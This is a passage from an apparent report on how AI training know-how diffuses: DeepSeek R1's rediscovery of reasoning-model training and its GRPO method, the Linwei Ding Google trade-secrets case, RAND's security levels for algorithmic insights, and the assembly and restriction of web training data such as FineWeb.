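| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (percent correct) | 75.7 | 71.5 |
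| SimpleQA, short factual questions (percent correct) | 47.0 | 30.1 |

The two models scored about the same on tasks where a program can check the answer, but R1 was well behind on factual knowledge. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions were too recent to have leaked into R1's training data, R1 solved 75 percent and o1 80 percent. Similar scores don't prove that the methods were the same, and outsiders can't compare the methods because OpenAI kept o1's secret.

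How long the rediscovery took also depends on the starting date, as it did with Collins's lasers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) repeats a rumour that Anthropic built a reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement. It adds that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so counting from the announcement would understate OpenAI's lead.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

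DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model it had already trained to predict text. It first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone.

Guo and colleagues collected questions whose answers a computer can check. For mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one, and for programming, a program ran the model's code against a set of tests. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model earned a further reward for marking where its reasoning ended and its answer began. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. They left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically. They also avoided using a second neural network as the judge, since a model in training tends to find wrong answers that score well with such a judge.

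For each question, the model wrote sixteen answers. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then compared every answer with the rest of its group. If r_i is the reward for answer i, its "advantage" is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) cover all the answers to that question. Training then makes the words of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the words of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

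If two answers in a group of eight are right, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. If all eight answers also earn the reward for correct layout, every reward and the mean rise by the same amount, so the advantages do not change.

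Right answers count for more when they are rare. If only one answer in sixteen is right, its advantage is about +3.87. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact values depend on how the standard deviation is computed. Some programs divide by one less than the number of answers, which would change the figures for the group of eight to +1.62 and −0.54.

Two further terms keep the training stable. One limits how far a single update can change the probability of an answer, and the other penalises the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each, which produced about 5.3 million answers.

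The older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will receive. This prediction is especially hard for a long chain of thought, since the model may reverse its conclusion halfway through. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this reduces the number of large models in memory from three to two. GRPO was not essential, though, since Guo and colleagues found in a test on a smaller model that PPO did nearly as well once they had tuned it carefully.

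During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without having been given examples of this. The answers also mixed English with Chinese and were hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, trained it again on about 800,000 selected answers, and finished with more reinforcement learning. The additional stages made the model much better at following instructions and writing but added only two points on AIME, so most of its mathematical ability came from the simple procedure used for R1-Zero.

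That procedure needs a good base model. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that when all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail all sixteen attempts 85 percent of the time. One that succeeds 15 percent of the time, about where DeepSeek's base model started on AIME, will fail them all only 7 percent of the time. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME and began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. The method worked once the researchers moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more.

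### Why it helps to know that something works

DeepSeek already had much of what it needed before o1 appeared. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes its use on the model family that R1 came from. But until September, nobody outside OpenAI had seen how far such training could go.

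Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others know they can do it too and put more effort into it. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would be worth $50 million if it succeeded. With a 10 percent chance of success, the expected return is $5 million, and a sensible manager spends the money on something else. If a competitor's success raises the estimated chance to 50 percent, the expected return becomes $25 million and the project goes ahead.

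The knowledge also changes how researchers interpret a failure. DeepSeek's first small models did not improve. Researchers who had never heard of o1 might reasonably have concluded that the idea was wrong, but knowing about o1 gave them grounds to try a larger model.

OpenAI's announcement still left much for others to work out. DeepSeek tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, and also tried a search procedure similar to the one Google's AlphaGo used to play Go. It gave up on using either at scale and published its reasons, which may spare other laboratories the same experiments. The published record does not show how much sooner R1 appeared because of o1, and DeepSeek might have developed it anyway.

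AlphaFold 2, a protein model from Google's DeepMind, is a similar case. DeepMind demonstrated it at a competition in late 2020 but at first explained only the outline of the method. The network used attention, took groups of related protein sequences as input, and predicted the three-dimensional structure directly. DeepMind did not publish the detailed architecture and training methods until 15 July 2021. The same day, a small academic team published RoseTTAFold, which it had built from the outline. Epoch AI estimates from a chart that RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 percent on a measure of structural accuracy and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2 percent.

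The academics had therefore come fairly close in about seven months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they used 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, about half as many as DeepMind, so compute rather than the missing details may explain some of the remaining difference.

### Smaller copies of R1

Anyone who wanted to repeat DeepSeek's work had much more information to work from. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that the licence even allowed people to train new models on R1's answers. Within days, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley had applied the R1-Zero procedure to an arithmetic puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Their project, TinyZero, cost less than $30 in computing. A model with 3 billion parameters learned to check and revise its attempts, while one with half a billion did not. However, the larger model had learned only one kind of puzzle, a much narrower task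 than competition mathematics.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) started from a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialised in mathematics. After 27 hours of training on eight chips, the model scored 43.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9 percent.

DeepSeek had also applied its procedure to a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, which reached 47 percent. In *DAPO*, Yu and colleagues (2025), who worked at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, report that their first attempt with the same base model and ordinary GRPO reached only 30 percent. They suspected that DeepSeek's paper had omitted important details. After making several changes of their own, they reached 50 percent with about half as many training steps as DeepSeek. Like the laser builders, they had difficulty working from published instructions, but they overcame it without visiting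 DeepSeek.

None of these copies matched R1. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on outputs from OpenAI's models, which would have made R1 easier to build, but the procedure produces some improvement without such help. Guo and colleagues tested it on a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 existed. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own tuned version.

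### What rediscovery costs

The final training runs for R1 were cheap. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for about 80 hours to train R1. Guo and colleagues count 147,000 chip-hours in total, including the generation of training examples, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This excludes salaries, the experiments on smaller models, and the base model, whose final training run DeepSeek had put at about $5.6 million. A laboratory without a strong base model would therefore have had to spend more than $294,000 to match R1's abilities.

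Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute it takes to invent new methods. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. He used each innovation's original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. The last two columns of this table show some of his figures converted using the H100 speed, 30 percent efficiency and rent of $2 an hour assumed earlier.

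| Innovation | Operations in the published experiments | Hardware, in H100-equivalents | Rent at today's assumed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.1 | $75 |
| PTD-P, a way to divide training among many chips (2021) | negligible | 484 | small, but on a large cluster |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention (2022) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 | $1,200 |
| Multi-head latent attention, which saves memory (2024) | 1.6 × 10²³ | not known | $290,000 |

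Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any operations. Most of these were ways to run the same calculation more efficiently, so their inventors did not have to train a whole model to see whether they worked. Some still needed hundreds of chips at once for a short test.

Barnett then estimated that about half of the innovations would have been possible if nobody had been allowed more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and also about half if everyone had been limited to eight H100 chips. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

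This conclusion is weaker than it looks because the innovations that the cap would have spared are mostly older ones. In Barnett's table, seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 6 × 10²² operations, well over ten times GPT-2's total. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount, the number of operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew by a factor of about 1.3. If the trend continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take 10²⁴ operations, or about $1.9 million at the same rental price. A cap that would have spared half of the past innovations might therefore block most of the new ones, unless researchers found ways to test their ideas on smaller models. Barnett expects them to economise to some extent.

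His figures also leave out failed experiments, because he could count only what researchers published. They leave out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything done after pretraining, including R1's reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI provides some evidence about the experiments that don't appear in papers. It finds that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more compute on experiments than on the final training runs of their models. Both can read the published literature and study their competitors' products, but they evidently still have to test a great deal themselves.

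### Can copying make up for a tenfold gap in compute?

Epoch AI uses this finding in a broader argument that copying methods cannot make up for having a tenth of the compute. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined in 2025.

Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute and the follower has 1. The leader secretly discovers a method that makes training three times as efficient, which raises its effective compute to 30. If the follower then works out the method, its own effective compute rises to 3. This cancels the leader's latest gain, but the follower is still behind by a factor of ten. To narrow the gap further, the follower needs improvements that the leader lacks, and if it publishes them, the leader can use them too. OpenAI, for example, was free to use GRPO after DeepSeek published it in February 2024. Researchers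 also move in both directions between rich and poor laboratories.

Epoch AI adds that even a follower that understood a new method at once would need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the leader would move ahead in the meantime. This point is weaker than the first, because a new way to train a finished base model doesn't require a new base model. DeepSeek applied the method to a base model it already had, and trained R1-Zero and R1 in a total of 278 hours, less than twelve days. A follower would have to train a new base model to adopt a new architecture or a new way to filter text.

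Epoch AI also cites economic research which found that a firm's market value rises by 2 or 3 percent when other firms in its field raise their research spending by 10 percent. Epoch AI concedes that this finding is not directly comparable with the efficiency of training an AI model.

The best argument against Epoch AI's conclusion is that copying results reduces the compute a follower needs for experiments. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and uses 75 for experiments and 25 to train its best model. A follower with 10 units that divided them the same way would have 2.5 units for training, a tenth of the leader's amount. If it could copy every result and skip the experiments, it could use all 10 for training, and the leader would have only 2.5 times as much. The spending of MiniMax and Zhipu AI shows that real followers can't skip the experiments, but it doesn't show how much more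 they would have spent with nobody to copy.

R1 gives the case some empirical support. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and speculates that training o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. If these figures are about right, DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics and programming contests with a tenth of the training compute. But DeepSeek had not caught up with OpenAI, which had announced a stronger successor to o1, called o3, a month before R1 came out.

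For many purposes, a follower only needs to match a particular model. Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, in which a follower can reach the leader's current level as training gets cheaper, even if the leader stays ahead.

Epoch AI's argument is stronger as a claim about who leads than about who can obtain a given capability. Even on who leads, Epoch AI does not rule out that another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could let a poorer laboratory compete at the frontier. Whether that happens depends partly on which stage of training the breakthrough affects. A follower can add a new kind of reinforcement learning to an existing model in days or weeks, but a method that helps only in huge pretraining runs, as Gundlach and colleagues believe the transformer does, favours the laboratory with more chips even when everyone knows about it. R1's twelve days of training may also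 have been unusually short. Barnett notes that developers are devoting more compute to reinforcement learning, and if that continues, the next method of this kind will take a follower more compute to copy.

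## The Google trade secrets case: theft and hiring of know-how

DeepSeek had to work out for itself how to train a reasoning model, but a company can also get a rival's methods from one of the rival's employees. Employees who change jobs usually break no law if they take only their skill and general knowledge, but copying confidential files for a new venture is probably a crime. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied files about the company's AI data centres while setting up a business in China.

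### What Ding took and how Google found out

Ding moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a January 2026 account of his trial, says he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

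Ding began looking for other work soon after the first uploads. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, which Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies as Rongshu. By early 2023 he was founding his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. That November he presented it in Beijing at the Demo Day of MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that trains and funds start-ups (The Wire China, *The Moonlighter*, 2026). In a document from the same month, Zhisuan referred to Google's platform of ten thousand "cards" (AI processors) and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China, an intern used his badge to make it look as if he were at the office.

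Google noticed the uploads very late. According to the indictment of March 2024, the company discovered in early December 2023 that Ding had uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had kept no copies. Google learned of his presentation in Beijing only after he resigned at the end of that month. It then searched its logs and found the earlier uploads, which had begun about nineteen months before.

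Prosecutors cited more than 500 files in the first indictment and more than 1,000 in the second, in February 2025. The Wire China gives a total of over 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages, in which prosecutors claimed to find 105 trade secrets.

### Verdict, acquittal and sentence

Police arrested Ding in Newark, California, on four counts of trade secret theft, each carrying up to ten years in prison (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). The second indictment charged him with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which carries up to fifteen years. Economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while knowing or intending that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

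Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets. One of them told the jury that being a bad employee "is not a crime", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026.

On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions and let the theft convictions stand. Ding had copied the files by spring 2023, but the evidence that he hoped to do business with the Chinese government dated from that autumn. In an order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge wrote that even this evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets.

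Prosecutors wanted nearly six years in prison, and the defence wanted three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison and two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for so serious an offence. Miller's (2026) *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* adds that Ding must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine.

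Judge Chhabria's descriptions of the theft are hard to reconcile. His August ruling called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), but at the sentencing he called it systematic and brazen. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal.

In October, more than four years after the first upload, the State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three connected firms, claiming that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to KSAT's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google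 engineer* (2026).

### What the files could and could not have enabled

The stolen secrets covered the hardware and software Google uses to train and run AI models. The hardware included Tensor Processing Units (AI chips Google designed), systems built from graphics processors, and a network card that moves data quickly between machines. The software lets chips communicate and makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. The Justice Department's list includes no model weights or training text, so nobody could have used the files to run a Google model.

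Google's documents could still have saved a competitor a good deal of work. A laboratory can test a new activation function on a few processors, but it can't find out what goes wrong with thousands of processors unless it has them. The documents recorded design choices made for clusters of that size, so a Chinese cloud company about to build its own cluster might have avoided some expensive mistakes by reading them.

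Zhisuan, by contrast, was a start-up looking for investors, and the files would not have given it any processors. Renting 10,000 H100s at the $2 an hour each assumed earlier would cost about $175 million a year. The descriptions of Google's chips would have interested a chip designer, but a designer still needs a factory able to make the chips. Ding told investors that he would copy and modify Google's technology. Modifying it would also have taken skilled engineers, since software built around one company's chips and network does not run on another's without changes.

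The case is good evidence that an employee can get thousands of pages out of Google unnoticed, but it is weak evidence about how much a receiver gains. The Straits Times article describes Zhisuan's product as a software platform for training AI models. According to Courthouse News, Ding argued in an earlier attempt to have the case dismissed that he had never managed to disclose the secrets. The Justice Department's account of the trial describes his plans and sales pitches but does not mention anyone building a supercomputer from the files.

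### Why some secrets are so easy to pass on

Ding needed files because the engineering he took was detailed, but other secrets are short enough to remember. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examine how a company could protect both kinds. They define algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. This includes methods for initially training a model, refining it later, and running it cheaply or well, but excludes model weights, raw datasets, compute and anything already public. Ding's files fit the definition only in part, because the software for coordinating chips counts as know-how but a chip itself is compute.

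Four properties determine how easily an insight leaks. The first is its size, because one person can memorise a few lines but not a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. The second is how many people need it for their work. The third is where it is kept, whether in code, slides or somebody's head. The fourth is whether outsiders can infer it from the product. RAND's example of an insight that outsiders easily notice is the idea of a reasoning model, which OpenAI revealed by selling one.

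An insight is also worth more to a thief if it works on many kinds of models and hardware, and if it will be a long time before it becomes obsolete or someone else discovers it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong relation between an insight's value and how hard it is to steal. The transformer's attention mechanism can be written in one line of algebra, and workshop participants said an idea like that could leak through an overheard phone call. An idea's value depends on its effect when a company applies it in a huge training run, regardless of how long it takes to explain.

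Most of the cost of a discovery is also in the search. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million testing 1,000 possible changes to its training method, at $100,000 each, and one works very well. A rival that had drawn up the same list would need only the number of the successful entry, which is about ten bits of information, or less than two characters of ordinary computer text. Learning that the other 999 failed would also be useful, and would take no longer to say. Real rivals don't have identical lists, and some will lack the tacit knowledge to make the successful change work, but they need less information the closer they are to the laboratory in skill and equipment.

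Unlike stolen model weights, a stolen method produces nothing until the thief trains a model with it, but the thief can reuse it in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a thief without compute, data or engineers could sell the method to someone who has them.

### What it would take to keep an insight secret

The RAND study drew on twenty experts, ten of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten of whom contributed separately. They rated how feasible various attacks would be for attackers of different strength. The study lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories, ranging from software flaws to bribery. Thirty-eight come from an earlier RAND report on protecting model weights. The other six are new, mainly because people can communicate an insight in ways that they can't communicate a large file. These six include risks from former employees and drawing information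 out of people in conversation.

The experts worried most about people. They saw employees who talk too freely at conferences or parties as a major risk that no technical control could prevent. They also judged several kinds of attack feasible even for an amateur with $1,000, because those attacks rely on the defender's carelessness.

The report then describes five security levels, each designed for a stronger attacker.

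| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic protection of computers and networks |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encrypted devices; sensitive research shared only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
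| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state behind them | Isolated networks, limits on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Cleared staff, no remote work, housing on site |

Level 3, which covers insiders such as Ding, includes software that looks for confidential data leaving the network. This software might well have caught his uploads in 2022, but it would do much less to stop a researcher from leaving with a good idea in his head. For that, the report relies on compartments, which limit how much any one person knows.

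Compartments also stop researchers in different groups from learning from one another. If 100 people can all talk freely, there are 4,950 possible pairs. Splitting them into ten sealed groups of ten leaves 450. This limits a spy in one group to at most a tenth of the staff, but it also removes 91 percent of the possible conversations. Most of those conversations would have been worthless, but nobody can tell in advance which ones. Researchers who can't see what another group has tried will sometimes repeat its failed experiments, wasting compute.

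At level 5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this is particularly hard for AI research, which often combines ideas from several areas. Level 4 rules out coding assistants that run on outside computers and requires the company to review what employees post on social media. The buildings and staff vetting for the top levels could take years and might need government help.

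The experts mostly agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether strict security was worth the burden. Those who wanted it accepted that it would be burdensome, and those who stressed the burden generally accepted that the threat was real. Only one of the twenty listed AI research as an expertise, whereas four worked in security engineering and four in security leadership, so the group knew more about threats than about how the study's measures would affect a laboratory's output. The study also doesn't specify which insights deserve protection. A company that expects its rivals to rediscover a method in four months, as happened with o1, has little reason to build a sealed laboratory to protect it.

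### Hiring as the lawful route

Arrow's observation that employees take knowledge with them when they change firms is especially relevant in California, where many of the leading laboratories are. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids most non-compete clauses, so an employer generally cannot forbid a researcher to join a rival. California courts have also refused to block a move merely because the employee would inevitably draw on what they know. Researchers who move may use their general skills immediately, but they may not take confidential files or use particular trade secrets. However, a former employer will find it difficult to prove that a researcher has used something they only remember.

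The disputes between xAI and OpenAI show where that line falls. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, alleging that he had copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. The following month it also sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to get its secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to amend it. The complaint described what departing employees did but gave no facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged any theft or used what they took.

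This is a serious obstacle for a company that has lost its secrets. The company may be able to tell from its own logs who copied a file, as Google did with Ding, but not what happened inside the competitor, where the damage occurs.

Other places allow employers more control. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had bound some of its staff in Britain to paid non-compete clauses of up to a year. Staff still know the company's methods when such a clause ends, but part of the time in which those methods are valuable has passed.

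Governments also try to influence where AI staff go. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports. China also recruits abroad. In late 2023, Ding applied to a government programme in Shanghai for attracting skilled people, known as a "talent plan", and promised to help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. Travel limits can stop researchers from taking jobs overseas, and perhaps from revealing confidential information at conferences, but they don't affect what companies publish, and DeepSeek published the training method for R1.

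A new employee can often help a company more than a stolen document can, because he can answer questions and notice mistakes, which is what most of Collins's laser builders needed. But he can work in only one place at a time, so his old employer loses his labour, though it may keep his ideas. It may lose some of those too if it has compartmentalised its work so strictly that few colleagues know what he knew.

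### How much is there to steal?

All this matters less if leading companies owe their position mostly to compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson tested that possibility in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (February 2026), using 809 models. They ran a regression, a statistical method that separates the influence of several factors on a result. In simplified form it is

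score = a + β log C + release-date effect + developer effect

where C is the compute used in training. The release-date effect captures progress that all developers shared. The developer effect captures whatever made one company's models better or worse than others of the same date and compute. If that effect is d, it is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(d/β). With a β of 0.5, for example, a developer effect of 0.55 equals three times the compute.

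One study found that compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the performance advantage of frontier models. Shared progress was worth as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. But developers differed by as much as a factor of 61, so there still seems to be a great deal of know-how that could be stolen.

The two findings are compatible because the frontier companies use so much more compute than everybody else. Suppose a leading model has 1,000 times the compute of an ordinary one and its developer's methods are three times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, compute makes up 86 percent of the total advantage. The ordinary developer could steal every method and still be behind by a factor of 1,000. But a rival with as much compute as the leader could close the whole gap by stealing the methods. The percentage therefore depends on which developers are compared, and theft is most worrying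 when the thief already has a large cluster.

The factor of 61 probably overstates what an employee could carry away. The developer effect includes the quality of a company's training data, which may fill many terabytes, and the benefit of training on the answers of a larger "teacher" model. A company with an excellent teacher will therefore look efficient even if its methods are ordinary. Mertens and colleagues also found that two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by more than a factor of 40, so a developer's name is only a rough guide to what its staff know.

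Other features of the study may lead it to understate the value of secrets. It counts a method that spread to everyone within months as shared progress, although whoever had it first had an advantage until then. The regression also gives each developer a single multiplier for all scales, but Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods help more in larger runs.

The main result rests on a single benchmark. The data end in March 2025, about two months after DeepSeek released R1, so they include little of the reinforcement learning that developers have since put more effort into. RAND's researchers point out that techniques applied after the initial training can bring large gains cheaply, so the study provides the least evidence about the secrets that might be most useful to a thief with modest hardware.

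How long a stolen method stays useful depends on how quickly public methods improve. A method that makes training three times as efficient saves the recipient about a year if public methods improve threefold annually. It saves less than six months at the rate Ho currently guesses, and almost two and a half years at the rate Patel and Han measured. By the time Google searched its logs, Ding had held his first files for longer than the first two of these periods, but not the third.

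## Web text: how training data was shared and then restricted

Ding's files contained no training text, but he could have downloaded a lot of it for free. The non-profit Common Crawl has been copying pages from the public web since 2007 and lets anyone download the copies. Google, Hugging Face and others made training datasets from them and published those. Since 2023, many websites have tried to stop AI companies from copying their pages, publishers have sued the companies or sold them licences, and the companies have spent more on data that was never on the web.

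### From Common Crawl to FineWeb

Common Crawl runs a crawler, a program that follows links between web pages and saves the pages. By mid-2024, Common Crawl had published 100 snapshots of the web. Building a crawler of this size takes considerable money and expertise, so most laboratories start from Common Crawl's copies, although OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers.

Raw web pages make poor training text because they are full of menus, advertisements and repeated passages. In 2019 Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google made a cleaner collection, C4, by applying simple rules to that year's April snapshot. They kept only English pages, dropped lines that did not end in a punctuation mark, and dropped pages that were very short or contained a curly bracket, which usually means computer code. They also deleted passages that appeared more than once.

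EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, published The Pile at the end of 2020. It combined text from Common Crawl with 21 other sources, including research papers, program code and books. EleutherAI used a classifier to select web pages similar to those OpenAI had collected for GPT-2. In 2024, Hugging Face built FineWeb from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, and Raffel also worked on it.

| Collection | Made by | Source | Tokens |
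|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Google, 2019 | One Common Crawl snapshot | 172 billion |
| The Pile | EleutherAI, 2020 | Common Crawl and 21 other sources | 340 billion |
| FineWeb | Hugging Face, 2024 | 96 Common Crawl snapshots | 15 trillion |
| FineWeb-Edu | Hugging Face, 2024 | Selected pages from FineWeb | 1.3 trillion |

### How much the filtering adds

*The FineWeb Datasets* describes how Hugging Face tested each data-processing step by training small models that were identical except for their data and comparing their average scores on eight benchmarks. Extracting the text from the original page code brought the first gain, because the text version Common Crawl supplies keeps too many menus. Removing adult sites, non-English text and garbled or repetitive pages brought another clear gain and left about 36 trillion tokens.

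The next step was to remove near-duplicates, and comparing every pair of pages in full would take far too long. The team used a shortcut called MinHash. It divides each page into overlapping runs of five words, gives every run a number that is effectively random, and notes the lowest. If s is the number of runs that two pages share, divided by the number of different runs in the two pages together, then s is also the chance that their lowest numbers match. The program repeated this with 112 sets of random numbers, arranged in 14 groups of eight, and treated two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers in any group matched. The chance of that is

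1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This works out to about 5 percent for pages with s = 0.5, 77 percent at 0.75 and over 99.9 percent at 0.9.

Hugging Face first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, starting from the newest. This deleted up to 90 percent of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens, but the resulting model was hardly better than one trained with all the duplicates left in. To find out why, the team took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the text that remained and another on a tidied version of the text they had deleted. The deleted text was better, while the remaining pages had more advertisements and meaningless lists of keywords. This is probably because good pages stay online for years and reappear in later snapshots, so the team had deleted their older copies and kept pages that soon vanished. When the team removed duplicates only within each snapshot, it kept 20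 trillion tokens, and its model matched one trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier open collection.

C4's filtering rules still improved results on one benchmark. The punctuation rule brought the largest single gain but deleted about 30 percent of the text. The other rules together did better than it did alone and deleted only about 7 percent, so Hugging Face used those. It then compared more than 50 statistics for good and bad text to find new rules, tested 16 candidates and kept three. One drops any page where no more than 12 percent of lines end in punctuation. The three rules removed another 22 percent of the text and raised the average score by about 1 percent.

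To build FineWeb-Edu, the team used Llama 3 to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings and used it to rate all of FineWeb. Pages that scored 3 or more made up 1.3 trillion tokens, under a tenth of the collection. A model trained on these pages scored 57 percent on ARC, a test of school science, compared with 46 percent for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary FineWeb. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it reached 33.6 percent after 38 billion tokens. A model trained on the next best open collection needed 300 billion tokens to reach a similar score.

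Everyone had access to the same raw pages, so these differences come from knowing what to delete. Finding that out for FineWeb took more than 70 test models and about 80,000 hours on H100 chips, or $160,000 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier, plus the researchers' time. Anyone who downloads FineWeb benefits from this work for free, but most frontier companies keep their filtering methods secret. Good datasets have therefore spread only when their makers chose to publish them. The FineWeb experiments used models of 1.7 billion parameters and cannot show how FineWeb compares with the private datasets.

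### Websites close their doors

Site owners can use a small file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, by name, to stay away. The convention dates from the 1990s, when sites used it mainly to manage search engines. After OpenAI announced the name of its crawler, GPTBot, in the summer of 2023, many site owners added it to their files.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) measured these restrictions in *Consent in Crisis*, a study for the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where training data comes from. They looked up old versions of robots.txt and the terms of service for about 14,000 websites whose text appears in C4 and two similar collections. Sites that completely barred at least one major AI organisation's crawler supplied about 1 percent of the tokens in these collections in mid-2023 and 5 to 7 percent by April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose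 from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year, and among news sites it rose from 3 percent to nearly 45 percent. Terms of service restricted the use of roughly half of all tokens, but most crawlers ignore such terms.

The blocks affected some companies much more than others. In the largest sources in C4, they covered 25.9 percent of tokens for OpenAI, 13.3 percent for Anthropic, 9.8 percent for Google's AI crawler and 4.1 percent for Meta. Longpre and colleagues think many site owners had not heard of the other crawlers or could not keep their block lists up to date. About 4.5 percent of sites blocked crawler names that Anthropic does not recognise as its own but did not block its real crawler. Sites also blocked Common Crawl, which many academic researchers rely on, about as often as Anthropic.

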